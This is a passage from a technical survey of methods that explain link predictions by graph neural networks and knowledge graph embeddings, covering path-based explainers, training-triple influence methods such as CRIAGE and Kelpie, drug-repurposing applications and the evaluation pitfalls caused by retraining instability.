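3. Give each remaining link $e$ an adjustable number $M_e$ and a weight $\sigma(M_e)$, as in GNNExplainer.
4. Find the five best paths from $s$ to $t$ under the current weights.
5. Change the numbers slightly by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the weights settle.
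6. Find the best paths once more and return as many as fit within a limit on the number of links.

With $k = 2$, the second step removes only dead ends, which cannot lie on a path between $s$ and $t$. Larger values can also remove useful connections. For example, an attribute that only two items share has two links, so $k = 3$ removes it, although it may be the most specific connection between them.

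The loss combines the prediction with the current paths:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P\big(Y = 1 \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{e \in E_{path}} M_e \;+\; \beta \sum_{e \notin E_{path}} M_e$$

The first term is GNNExplainer's prediction loss. The other two raise the weights of the links on the five best paths, $E_{path}$, and lower all other weights. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these two effects.

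The best paths are those with the highest score, where

$$\text{Score}(p) = \sum_{(u,v) \in p} \big[\log \sigma(M_{uv}) - \log D_v\big]$$

and $D_v$ is the number of links at node $v$, its degree. No term in the sum is positive, so a long path tends to score badly. So does a path through a node with many links. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map, finds the best path if we treat each link's negative score as its length.

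Zhang and colleagues justify the degree penalty with the example of a customer who bought vanilla cookies and is then recommended vanilla ice cream. Both products belong to "grocery", but so do countless others, so a path through "vanilla" is more informative. Suppose that 10 products have the attribute "vanilla" and 1,000 have "grocery". Even if the mask gives both "grocery" links the full weight of 1, the "vanilla" path ties with the "grocery" path at a weight of only 0.1 per link. A model that relied on the broad category could therefore get an explanation about vanilla, because the degree penalty, unlike the mask, reflects what people find informative rather than what the model uses.

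### Testing the paths on graphs and on people

Zhang and colleagues needed graphs with known explanations, so they built two. For the first, they took a real citation graph and added a "likes" link from an author to a paper if the two were already joined by a short path through nodes with few links. They then trained an R-GCN to predict the "likes" links and counted the paths that had led to each link as its correct explanation. The second was an artificial shop graph with "likes" links added by the same rule. The table gives each method's AUC for finding the links on the correct paths.

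| Graph | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| Shop | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.954 |

The reported gains of 9 to 35% are absolute differences in AUC between PaGE-Link and GNNExplainer in this table, so 9% means 0.09. They overstate the case for PaGE-Link because its path score favors paths that fit the rule used to create the correct explanations. A method with this preference would do well even if it ignored the model. The test also assumes that the R-GCN learned the rule, but the model might have predicted the same links from other patterns. Deleting the paths and rerunning the model would have addressed both problems.

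For the human study, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 predicted links at random from the citation graph. In one of their published examples, the model recommends a paper on bicycle corridors to the author Vipin Kumar, and PaGE-Link's best path runs through Shashi Shekhar, who wrote that paper and had written an earlier one with Kumar. Respondents saw the explanations from all three methods, unlabelled, and chose the one that best explained the model's prediction. They were graduate students, postdocs, engineers, research scientists and professors, some of whom knew nothing about GNNs. At least three people answered each question, and 78.79% of the 340 responses favoured PaGE-Link. Respondents could see the graph but could not examine the model, so they could judge only how convincing an explanation was.

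### One node, several routes

A path is more informative than the name of an influential node, because a node can affect a prediction along several routes. *Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two authors who have each written a paper with the same third person and have also published at the same conference. If a model classifies one of them as an AI researcher partly because of the other, either connection could be responsible. Deleting the other author doesn't show which, because it removes both connections, and deleting a single link can also break other routes that use it.

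Their method, xPath, blocks one route and leaves the others open. Although it explains node classification, the same problem arises for predicted links. Suppose information from node D reaches node A along D→C→B→A and also along D→C→A. To block only the longer route, xPath rewires the graph:

1. Create copies C′ and B′ with the same features and types as C and B.
2. Remove the link from D to C and add one from D to C′.
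3. Add links from C′ to B′ and from C′ to A, but none from B′ to A.

Information from D can still reach A through C′, but along the longer route it stops at B′. Other nodes still send their information through the original B and C. Li and colleagues prove that the rewiring blocks every flow along the chosen path, including flows that go back and forth on the way, and keeps an equivalent of every other flow. However, the copies may change the output of a network that adds up or averages neighbours' features, because in this example A now receives C's features twice, once from C and once from C′.

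The influence score of a path compares the model's predictions before and after the rewiring. It lies between 0 and 2 if the class changes and between -2 and 0 if it doesn't. In the ACM graph, two paths connected one paper to a second paper. The path through a shared author scored 1.04, and the path through a shared subject scored -1.00. Blocking the author path changed the first paper's predicted class, while blocking the subject path had almost no effect. An explainer that scored only nodes would have reported the second paper without distinguishing the two connections.

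Trying every path would take too long, so xPath starts at the target node and extends paths backwards one link at a time, keeping a handful with the highest scores. With about five nodes per explanation, it preserved at least 94.5% of the correct predictions in each of nine combinations of dataset and model, and it beat all competitors in eight of them. In the ninth, paths through subjects filled most explanations, because subjects have far more links than authors. These paths had the highest individual scores, but they repeated each other and left out something the model needed. Li and colleagues replaced the last path in each explanation with the best one that involved an author, and this preserved every prediction. Jiang and colleagues' later comparison with random links was much less favourable to xPath.

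### Predicted facts in a knowledge graph

In a knowledge graph, the explanation also depends on the relation that the model predicts. A path that supports "was born in" may be weak evidence for "works in", even for the same person and city. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Chang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents Power-Link, a method designed for this case. It trains a small network to score each link from six vectors, which represent the subject, relation and object of both the link and the predicted triple. The same link can therefore receive different scores for different predicted relations.

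Power-Link also drops the repeated search for the best paths. Early in training, the weights are close to arbitrary, so PaGE-Link may select poor paths and then reinforce them. The search is also hard to run in parallel. Power-Link instead strengthens all short paths between $s$ and $t$ at once with a matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the score of the link from $i$ to $j$. In the squared matrix, the entry for $s$ and $t$ is

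$$(M^2)_{st} = \sum_j M_{sj}\, M_{jt}$$

which multiplies the two scores along each path of two links and adds up the results. Higher powers do the same for longer paths, although they also include routes that visit a node twice. Dividing by the number of paths and taking a root gives an average link score for paths of length $l$:

$$P^{(l)} = \left( \frac{(M^l)_{st}}{(A^l)_{st}} \right)^{1/l}$$

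Here $A$ has a 1 for every link and a 0 elsewhere, so $(A^l)_{st}$ counts the paths of $l$ links from $s$ to $t$. Suppose there are two paths of two links each, with link scores of 0.9 and 0.8 on the first and 0.5 and 0.4 on the second. Multiplying the scores along each path and adding the products gives 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. Dividing by the number of paths gives 0.46, and the square root, taken because each path has two links, is about 0.68. The loss falls as the average over all lengths up to three rises, and it also includes the usual prediction loss and a penalty on the size of the mask. The shortest-path search runs only once, after training. For 500 predictions, Power-Link took 21 minutes and PaGE-Link took 68.

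Chang and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the paths by deleting the links on the best ones and counting how often the predicted triple fell in the model's ranking. The table gives the results as percentages for one model, a GNN with DistMult scoring, on FB15k-237, a knowledge graph of 14,541 entities and 237 relations.

| Method | 1 path deleted | 3 paths deleted | 5 paths deleted |
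|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Link | 62.9 | 77.2 | 83.6 |
| PaGE-Link | 58.8 | 74.6 | 83.2 |
| Power-Link without the path term | 59.9 | 68.3 | 73.9 |
| Power-Link without the prediction term | 16.8 | 22.0 | 23.8 |

Without the prediction term, Power-Link still finds paths that join the two entities, but it no longer checks them against the model. Deleting such a path lowered the ranking in only 17% of cases, compared with 63% for the full method, so a path that connects the right entities is often not one the prediction depends on. The path term makes much less difference. Across the nine models that Chang and colleagues explained on this graph, deleting Power-Link's best path lowered the ranking in 1.4% to 62.9% of cases. Where the figure is low, the model may have many alternative paths, or it may rely mainly on what it has learned about the two entities.

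A second human study casts doubt on the first. Chang and colleagues asked AI researchers with little knowledge of GNNs to pick the best explanations, and allowed more than one choice. Power-Link received 64.7% approval over 300 evaluations, PGExplainer 58.7%, GNNExplainer 56.7% and PaGE-Link 55.0%. This time all four methods showed paths, because Chang and colleagues ran a shortest-path search on the masks of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The two studies used different graphs and models, but PaGE-Link's fall from first place to last suggests that respondents in the first study mostly liked seeing paths, whichever method chose them.

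Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) argue that path methods are slow and that paths can express too little, so their *RAW-Explainer* returns a small connected subgraph instead. A random walk that repeatedly restarts at the query's subject and at the most likely answers marks out a region of the graph, and training raises the mask weights inside it. During this training, a second GNN, trained on graphs with missing links, evaluates the masked graph, because the original model may behave erratically on so small a part of the graph. The mask is trained to select links that support the correct answer, even where the original model predicted something else. The resulting subgraph may therefore explain why a fact is true without explaining why the original model predicted it.

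### What a path from a drug to a disease can show

This distinction is especially important in drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. A model predicts a "treats" link between a drug and a disease, and researchers have to decide whether the prediction deserves a laboratory test or a clinical trial. A path from the drug through a gene to the disease looks like a mechanism they could investigate. It can support three separate claims:

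- the path exists in the knowledge graph;
- the model used the path to make its prediction;
- the path describes how the drug acts on the disease.

Looking up a path's links shows whether the path exists in the graph. Testing whether the model relies on the path requires changing the model's input, and showing that the path is biologically correct requires biological evidence. A model can rely on a biologically wrong path or ignore a correct one.

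The first claim means little in a dense graph. Hetionet, a widely used biomedical knowledge graph, combines 29 sources on subjects such as drugs, genes, diseases and side effects. The version used in *K-Paths* (Abdullahi, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) has 33,765 nodes and 1,690,693 links, or about 100 links per node. If these links were spread at random, about 30 paths of three links would join any two nodes. Real links cluster, so some pairs have far more paths and others have none, but a path can easily connect a drug and a disease without any medical reason.

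Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, try to find the paths worth reading. Their method, REx, trains an agent by reinforcement learning, so the agent tries many routes and gradually repeats those that earn a high reward. It starts at the drug and chooses one link at a time, knowing only the drug and its current position. The search stops when it reaches the disease. The reward for a path $p$ is

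$$R(p) = \big[\,p \text{ reaches the disease}\,\big] \times \big(\text{average information content of } p\big)$$

where the square bracket is 1 or 0 and the information content of a node $v$ is

$$IC(v) = -\log \frac{\deg(v)}{|G|}$$

with $|G|$ the number of triples in the graph. In a graph with a million triples, a node that appears in 10,000 of them has an information content of 4.6 (with natural logarithms), and a node that appears in 10 has 11.5. The agent therefore earns more for a path through a specific gene than for one through "cancer", much as PaGE-Link prefers "vanilla" to "grocery".

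The number of links also depends on how much attention a topic has received and how finely a database divides it. REx corrects for this by grouping similar entities and counting their links separately for each relation. The correction improved the agent's own predictions on Hetionet, raising the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer) from 0.391 to 0.427. Grouping entities without counting links separately for each relation lowered it to 0.370.

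The first factor of the reward, which Nunes and colleagues call "fidelity", measures only whether the path reaches the disease. The reward does not use any other model's output. Nunes and colleagues propose giving REx hypotheses from a separate predictor. REx can then find paths that support a hypothesis, but these paths cannot show why the predictor made it.

REx found an average of 12 relevant paths per hypothesis in Hetionet. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign of how complex drug repurposing is, since a drug may be connected to a disease through several genes, related drugs and related diseases. The method's reward also makes a high number likely, because it requires a path to be specific and to reach the disease but does not measure whether the hypothesis would be weaker without that path. REx then groups the paths by meta-path, keeps the most informative one from each group and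 merges them into a single graph, so the reader sees different kinds of connection instead of many versions of the same one.

### Whether the model used the path

K-Paths also selects paths without using a predictor, but it then gives them to one. It retrieves paths of up to three links between a drug and a disease, keeps one for each sequence of relations, and rewrites up to ten of them as sentences for a language model. Abdullahi and colleagues tested this by having the model sort drug–disease pairs into three categories, one of which was "disease modifying". Adding the paths raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, from 51.9 to 64.4 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 59.0 to 67.5 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Newer models contain more medical knowledge and may gain less from the paths.

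These gains show that the paths together influence the predictions, but not which path matters in a given case. When asked about vincristine and muscle cancer, the model first answered that the drug was not a treatment. It changed its answer to "disease modifying" after receiving paths that stated, among other things, that vincristine treats kidney cancer, which resembles muscle cancer, and that it lowers the activity of the gene TP53, which is associated with muscle cancer. Either statement alone could have been enough to change the answer. Repeating the question with each one removed in turn would help show which mattered. Paths may also be unnecessary. After fine-tuning on the same task, the smaller model scored 79.9 with written definitions of the drugs and diseases and 76.7 with paths.

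TxGNN, from Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, has an explainer that does examine the predictor. TxGNN ranks 7,957 drugs for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. It combines a relational GNN with DistMult scoring and, when little is known about a disease, uses information from similar diseases. After training, the GraphMask method learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every link in the knowledge graph, and the explainer shows users the important links as paths between the drug and the disease.

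Huang and colleagues tested the mask by keeping only the links that scored above 0.5, then only those that scored below it. The area under the precision–recall curve, for which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.890 to 0.886 in the first case and to 0.628 in the second. The high-scoring links are therefore nearly sufficient for TxGNN's overall performance and largely necessary for it. But they make up 14.9% of the graph's 8 million links, or about 1.2 million. A clinician sees only a few of these, and the test does not show whether those few are enough for the prediction they are meant to explain.

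### Whether the path is biologically true

In a pilot study, twelve experts (five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists) tested TxGNN's explanations. Each judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct. According to Huang and colleagues, the explanations raised participants' accuracy by 46% and confidence by 49%, although participants also took longer to decide. Eleven of the twelve found the predictions and explanations valuable.

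The study is small, and its mix of predictions makes the accuracy figure hard to interpret. Anyone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time, so the explanations would have raised accuracy even if they only made people more trusting. Separate results for the four wrong predictions would show whether the paths helped people spot errors, which is what a clinician most needs from them.

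To check the biology more directly, Nunes and colleagues compared the kinds of path REx produced with those that Hetionet's creators had identified in 2017 as important for drug repurposing. Of REx's 12 kinds, 8 matched, but Nunes and colleagues also count 5 that did not, so one of these figures must be wrong. Most of the unmatched kinds differed only in using "palliates" where the known kind has "treats". Two life sciences graduates also rated ten explanations and always preferred REx to MINERVA, an earlier path-finding agent.

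A match between kinds of path is weak evidence for any one path. A drug–gene–disease path may be a sensible kind of explanation even when the particular gene has nothing to do with the drug's effect. In Hetionet, REx also favoured paths through shared side effects. Two drugs with the same side effect may well work in similar ways, but the side effect does not treat the disease.

All the links in a path can be true, and the prediction too, without the path being the mechanism. Nunes and colleagues explain the use of vincristine against blood cancers partly by a path that runs from the drug to lymphatic cancer, which it treats, then to the gene TIA1 and on to blood cancer. They found support for the individual links in the medical literature, and doctors do use vincristine against blood cancers. But the path is only an argument that the two cancers are alike. It leaves out tubulin, the protein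 that vincristine binds to stop cells from dividing.

A path may also not show the direction of an effect. TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, was the sleeping pill zolpidem, and the path ran through the gene GABRG2. This gene codes for part of the receptor through which zolpidem sedates the brain, so the link at first seemed to be a reason not to give the drug to patients whose brains are already underactive. Huang and colleagues then found case reports and some clinical studies in which zolpidem instead temporarily improved speech, movement and alertness in people with severe neurological conditions. The link between zolpidem and GABRG2 is the same whether the drug helps or harms patients with Kleefstra syndrome, and only a trial could establish which.

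## Tracing a knowledge graph prediction to the facts it was trained on

Explainers that mask or delete links do not work on a knowledge graph embedding such as DistMult, because it scores triples from vectors alone. Power-Link could mask links only because the models it explained pass messages along them. Measuring how much each input matters, for example with gradients, does not help either. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that this would only show which numbers in the vectors mattered, and those numbers mean nothing to a person.

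The useful question is which training triples gave the vectors their values. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, define the influence of a training triple $x$ on a prediction $(s, r, o)$ as

$$\Delta(x) = f(s, r, o) - f_{-x}(s, r, o)$$

where $f$ is the score from the original model and $f_{-x}$ the score from a model trained again without $x$. In their example, a model predicts that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante of Bavaria. The prediction changes if the training data no longer include the fact that Ferdinand Maria is Violante's father.

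Computing influence exactly requires retraining the model from scratch for each candidate triple or set of triples. Testing every set of up to four triples from 20 candidates would take 6,195 training runs for one prediction. The methods below estimate influence with less computation, and each considers only some of the triples. An example from Rossi and colleagues shows how they differ. A model predicts (Barack Obama, nationality, USA) from a graph which states that Obama was president of the USA, that he was born in Honolulu, that Honolulu is in the USA and that Bill Gates supported Obama.

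### Estimating the effect from gradients

CRIAGE, the method of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, considers only triples with the same object as the prediction. To explain Obama's nationality, it can return his presidency or the location of Honolulu, but not his place of birth. It assumes that removing such a triple changes only the object's vector $e_o$.

The score is the product $z^{\top} e_o$, where $z$ combines the vectors of the subject and the relation. (DistMult multiplies them entry by entry.) CRIAGE therefore only has to estimate how far $e_o$ would move. Training ends where the gradient of the loss is zero, and removing a triple takes away its part of that gradient. A first-order approximation then gives the new position of $e_o$, and the influence comes to

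$$\Delta(x) \approx (1-p)\; z^{\top} \big(H + p(1-p)\, z_x z_x^{\top}\big)^{-1} z_x$$

Here $z_x$ is the combined vector for the removed triple and $p$ is the model's probability that this triple is true. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to $e_o$ and measures how strongly the training data constrain the object's vector. A triple has a large influence if it pulls that vector in the same direction as the prediction and little else constrains the vector. Suppose the vectors have a single entry, with $z = z_x = 1$ and $p = 0.8$. The influence is 0.30 if $H$ is 0.5, but only 0.04 if $H$ is 5. A single triple is therefore unlikely to have much influence on an object with thousands of facts, such as the USA.

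Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimate by removing triples one at a time and retraining. The rank correlation between the estimated and true influences was 0.94 on one graph and 0.99 on another, while ranking the triples by the model's own scores gave correlations of about zero. But the graphs had only 14 and 104 entities, and the vectors had ten entries. The formula scales to large graphs because the size of $H$ depends only on the length of the vectors, but the same check would be hard to run on them.

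They also used influence to find errors in the data. They planted a false triple next to each of 100 known facts and guessed that the neighbouring triple with the least influence was the false one. The guess was right in 42% of cases, compared with 20% for a random guess, and in 55% when the false triple had the same relation as the known fact.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, took the position of an attacker who tampers with the training data to make a model reject a particular fact. They target the vectors of entities because a relation appears in far more triples, so a few deletions hardly change its vector. The direct version of their method, usually called Data Poisoning, works as follows:

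1. Compute the gradient of the predicted score with respect to the subject's vector $e_s$, and take a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
2. For every training triple $(s, r_i, o_i)$ with the same subject, compute
$$\eta_i = f(e_s, r_i, o_i) - \lambda\, f(e_s + \epsilon, r_i, o_i)$$
3. Return the triples with the highest $\eta_i$. The user sets their number in advance.

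With $\lambda = 1$, $\eta_i$ is how much the triple's own score falls when the subject's vector moves. A large fall suggests that the triple and the prediction pull that vector in the same direction. For Obama, the method can return his presidency or his birth in Honolulu, but not the fact that Honolulu is in the USA. It also uses the same step $\epsilon$ for every candidate, whereas CRIAGE estimates how far the vector would move if a given triple were missing.

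Zhang and colleagues deleted one triple per prediction from WN18, a graph of relations between words, and the mean reciprocal rank of TransE, an early embedding model, fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Deleting a random triple about the same entity lowered it only to 0.36. On FB15k, whose entities have more facts each, four deletions per prediction lowered it from 0.26 to 0.19. They also deleted triples about neighbouring entities, which is harder to detect. On FB15k, 20 of these deletions per prediction lowered it only to 0.22.

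### Retraining a copy of one entity

Both gradient methods score triples one at a time, which is a problem when a prediction has several independent supports. Rossi and colleagues expect that removing Obama's presidency alone would not change his predicted nationality, because the graph also records that he belonged to the 109th US Congress. Their method, Kelpie, therefore looks for sets of up to four triples:

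1. Collect the training triples that contain the subject, and keep the 20 whose other entity is closest to the predicted object in the graph. Obama's presidency has distance 0 because it contains the USA itself. His birth in Honolulu has distance 1 and the support from Bill Gates distance 2.
2. Add a copy of the subject to the trained model, with the same triples and a random starting vector. Train only this vector and keep everything else fixed.
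3. Train a second copy without the candidate triples.
4. Compare the rank of the predicted object for the two copies. The number of places it loses is the relevance of the candidate set.
5. Test single triples first, then larger sets, starting with those whose members did best individually. Stop when a set reaches a chosen relevance, for which Rossi and colleagues recommend five places. If none does, return the best set found.

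Each copy requires training one vector, while a full run on FB15k-237 trains 14,778 vectors. Kelpie compares the second copy with the first rather than with the original entity, because training a copy can shift the rank slightly even when no triple is missing.

Kelpie's main assumption is that the rest of the model would have been the same without the removed triples. But the original training used those triples, so the fixed vectors retain some of their influence. Honolulu's vector, for instance, still reflects Obama's birth there. Kelpie also excludes from its candidates any triple that does not contain the prediction's subject, such as the one giving Honolulu's location. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) report further problems with the way Kelpie filters candidates. Kondylakis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, confirms that Kelpie's experiments can be reproduced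 with similar results.

### Explaining the model with rules from its data

Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022), explain predictions without looking at the model at all. They run AnyBURL, a program that learns logical rules from a knowledge graph, on the training data. For each prediction, their explainer finds the rule with the highest confidence that leads to the same conclusion, and returns the one or two triples that satisfy its conditions. Confidence is the share of a rule's predictions that are correct. One of their examples concerns the nationality of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro:

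$$\text{nationality}(X, Y) \leftarrow \text{born}(X, Z) \wedge \text{located}(Z, Y) \qquad \text{confidence } 0.76$$

The explanation is that Sawashiro was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan. In the Obama example, the same rule would return both his birth in Honolulu and Honolulu's location, which no other method here can do. The rule also shows why the triples matter. Without the rule that cheese usually contains what milk contains, "milk contains carbohydrate" would seem an odd reason to predict that cheese does too.

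Betz and colleagues assume that an embedding picks up the same regularities as the rules. They tested this with ComplEx, a relative of DistMult that uses complex numbers so that a relation need not hold in both directions. They took 100 correct top-ranked predictions on WN18RR, a revised version of WN18, deleted one triple from each explanation and retrained the model. Only 19.7% of the predictions still ranked first, compared with 88.0% after deleting a random triple near the prediction. With the strongest competing method, which had full access to the model, 19.3% still ranked first. That method, from *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), looks for training triples that resemble the prediction in their vectors or gradients.

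Many of these predictions can be inferred from the reverse triple, which WN18RR often contains. For example, a model can infer that "breakable" is related to "break" from the fact that "break" is related to "breakable". Data Poisoning missed most of these reverse triples and left 94.9% of predictions ranked first, more than random deletion did. If the implementation followed the original method, it considered only triples with "breakable" as their subject and could not have found the reverse triple, whose subject is "break".

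The success on WN18RR suggests that rules can identify what an embedding relies on when the data contain one obvious reason for a prediction. But the explainer returns the same rule for every model trained on the same data, so it cannot show when one of them relies on something else. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) presents KGEPrisma, which also returns rules and facts but starts from the model's vectors. It finds entities with similar vectors and looks for patterns their neighbourhoods share.

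| Method | What it needs | Triples it considers | What it returns | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | vectors, loss function | same object as the prediction | one triple | only the object's vector moves |
| Data Poisoning (direct) | vectors, score function | same subject as the prediction | a fixed number of triples | triples that lose score when the subject moves support the prediction |
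| Kelpie | the model and its training method | 20 that contain the subject | one to four triples | the rest of the model stays the same |
| AnyBURL explainer | training data only | those that satisfy a short rule | a rule with one or two triples | the model has learned what the rules express |

### Short and effective explanations

Comparing these methods is difficult because some return one triple and others four. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, propose to judge every explanation $X$ by two goals at once:

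$$\text{minimise } |X| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{maximise } \Psi(X)$$

where $|X|$ is the number of triples and $\Psi$ measures their effect on the prediction. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good on both counts and strictly better on one. Suppose that removing one triple moves a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing a certain pair moves it to rank 31. Neither explanation beats the other, and the choice depends on how much the reader values brevity.

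The definition of $\Psi$ depends on the type of explanation. A necessary explanation is the smallest set $X$ of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the prediction's rank the most, so $\Psi(X) = R'(X) - R$, where $R$ is the original rank and $R'(X)$ is the rank after retraining. This is looser than the definition of "necessary" used for GNNs, which requires the removal to change the predicted class. Keeping the set small usually conflicts with worsening the rank as much as possible, so there is typically a range of best explanations with different lengths.

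A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of triples that changes the rank as little as possible when the model trains on them alone. In this case $\Psi(X) = R - R'(X)$. This test is easy with a GNN because the trained weights stay in place while the explainer removes links. An embedding model has to learn its vectors from the triples, and three triples are far too few to learn anything useful. Most of the 14,541 entities being ranked would keep random vectors.

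Researchers have tried two ways around this. One trains a GNN to imitate the embedding's scores and freezes most vectors at the values learned from the whole graph. Lonardi and colleagues object that the frozen vectors contain information from the triples the test is supposed to exclude. The other, used by Kelpie, transfers the explanation to different entities. If the triples are sufficient to predict Obama's nationality, giving them to Xi Jinping should make the model predict that Xi is American.

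Lonardi and colleagues show what the transfer can miss. A model predicts (Paris, city in, Europe), and the graph contains the path

$$\text{Paris} \to \text{Île-de-France} \to \text{France} \to \text{Europe}$$

in which every link means "located in". All three triples together are a sufficient explanation. Kelpie's test, however, replaces Paris with another city, such as Los Angeles, and can therefore only use triples that contain Paris. It adds the false fact that Los Angeles is in Île-de-France and checks whether the model now places Los Angeles in Europe. If it does, the first triple counts as sufficient, although the inference also needs the other two triples, which were in the training data all along. The result also depends on which entities receive the triples. Rossi and colleagues used ten, fewer than 0.1% of the entities in FB15k-237.

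### A test on fifty predictions

To compare the methods, Lonardi and colleagues trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 and randomly chose 50 correct predictions that it had ranked first. For each method, they computed a necessary explanation for every prediction, removed all 50 explanations from the training data at once and retrained the model. The fewer predictions that still rank first after retraining, the more the removed triples mattered.

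| Method | Triples per explanation | Still ranked first | Average places lost | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 72% | 0.58 | 0.821 |
| Kelpie, limited to one triple | 1 | 78% | 0.28 | 0.882 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.890 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 86% | 0.16 | 0.927 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% | 0.14 | 0.973 |

Most predictions remained in place under every method. Kelpie had the largest effect, but it removed almost four times as many triples as the others. Full Kelpie, which could remove up to four triples, displaced 14 of the 50 predictions, compared with 11 when it was limited to one. By the standard of Lonardi and colleagues, full Kelpie and Data Poisoning are both among the best, since Kelpie has the larger effect and Data Poisoning gives shorter explanations.

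An average length of 3.92 also means that Kelpie returned the maximum of four triples for at least 46 of the 50 predictions. Its search stops early when a smaller set reaches the target, so smaller sets rarely reached it. The recommended target is a drop of five places in rank, but the average drop after actual retraining was 0.58. Other training facts were evidently enough to support most of these predictions.

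CRIAGE displaced only two predictions, perhaps because it is restricted to triples with the same object. Popular objects have many other triples that keep their vectors from changing much. CRIAGE's average loss of 0.14 places makes it look almost as good as the AnyBURL explainer, which displaced seven predictions. Lonardi and colleagues attribute this to a single outlier. The averages in the table are consistent with only one pair of ranks for the two displaced predictions, second and seventh.

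Data Poisoning and single-triple Kelpie change places depending on the measure. Data Poisoning has the larger average loss, but Kelpie has the lower mean reciprocal rank and displaces one more prediction. Lonardi and colleagues use a smaller example to show how such disagreements arise. Two predictions both start at rank 2, which gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5, and three explainers change the ranks as follows:

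| Explainer | New ranks | Average places lost | Mean reciprocal rank | Still in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 3 | 0.31 | 1 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |

B and C cause the same total loss of places, and A causes three times as much, yet mean reciprocal rank puts B clearly ahead of C and almost level with A. This is because the measure gives most weight to changes near the top. Falling from first to second place lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, which is more than any fall from second place can. The measure also doesn't show that A and C each left one prediction unchanged. Lonardi and colleagues recommend choosing predictions that all start at the same rank, as they did with the 50, and reporting the average number of lost places together with the length of the explanations.

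### When retraining alone changes the prediction

Lonardi and colleagues do not report what happens when the model is retrained without removing any triples. Betz and colleagues ran this test on the same graph, also with ComplEx, and 22.7% of their top-ranked predictions lost first place. When they removed one triple from each AnyBURL explanation, 26.5% did. The deletions added less than four percentage points, so most of the apparent effect came from retraining. Removing random triples displaced only 19.0%, fewer than removing none. On WN18RR, retraining alone displaced just 2.8%, so it explains little of the large effects of deletion there.

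Betz and colleagues attribute the small effects on FB15k-237 to redundant evidence. The graph also records that Sawashiro lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, so the model can infer the nationality without the place of birth.

They also found an error in the evaluation method that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. Rankings normally skip other correct answers, so that a model is not penalized for ranking a different true fact first. The earlier method stopped skipping some of these answers after the deletions. In a check that left the model unchanged, this alone lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 1.0 to 0.756. With the deletions and retraining included, it fell to 0.619, so the change in scoring accounted for almost two thirds of the decline.

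Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, have since measured how much embeddings vary from one training run to the next. They trained seven kinds of model on three graphs, five times each, with different random seeds. Overall accuracy barely changed. ComplEx on FB15k-237, for example, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.001. But for most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave different top answers to roughly 40% of the queries.

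Answers ranked below the top one differed even more between runs. Two runs of RotatE, a model that represents relations as rotations, shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers on FB15k-237. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs. The vectors also changed between runs of DistMult, with an entity keeping on average only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours from one run to another. This instability may make methods such as KGEPrisma less reliable, because they build explanations from similar vectors.

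This instability appeared even when only one source of randomness varied, whether the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the choice of false triples for training or the random switching-off of parts of the model. Using a different type of graphics processor with the same seeds changed the predictions about as much. More accurate versions of a model were not reliably more stable than average ones. TransE was the exception among the models, with 80% to nearly 100% of its top answers unchanged. Combining the rankings of five runs by a vote reduced the instability but did not remove it.

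These figures cover all test queries, including many that the models answer wrongly. Correct top-ranked predictions are probably more stable, but the 22.7% found by Betz and colleagues shows that they also change. A prediction can therefore lose first place after a deletion either because it depended on the deleted triple or because the second run differed by chance. Fixing the random seed does not separate these two causes, since removing a triple changes the order in which the model trains on the others.

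The comparison of 50 predictions still has some value despite this. The retraining for CRIAGE also removed 50 triples, and 48 predictions kept first place, so random variation was probably smaller than in the experiment by Betz and colleagues. Kelpie's 14 displaced predictions are hard to explain by chance alone. But the gap between 78% and 80% is a single prediction, so another run could easily reverse it.

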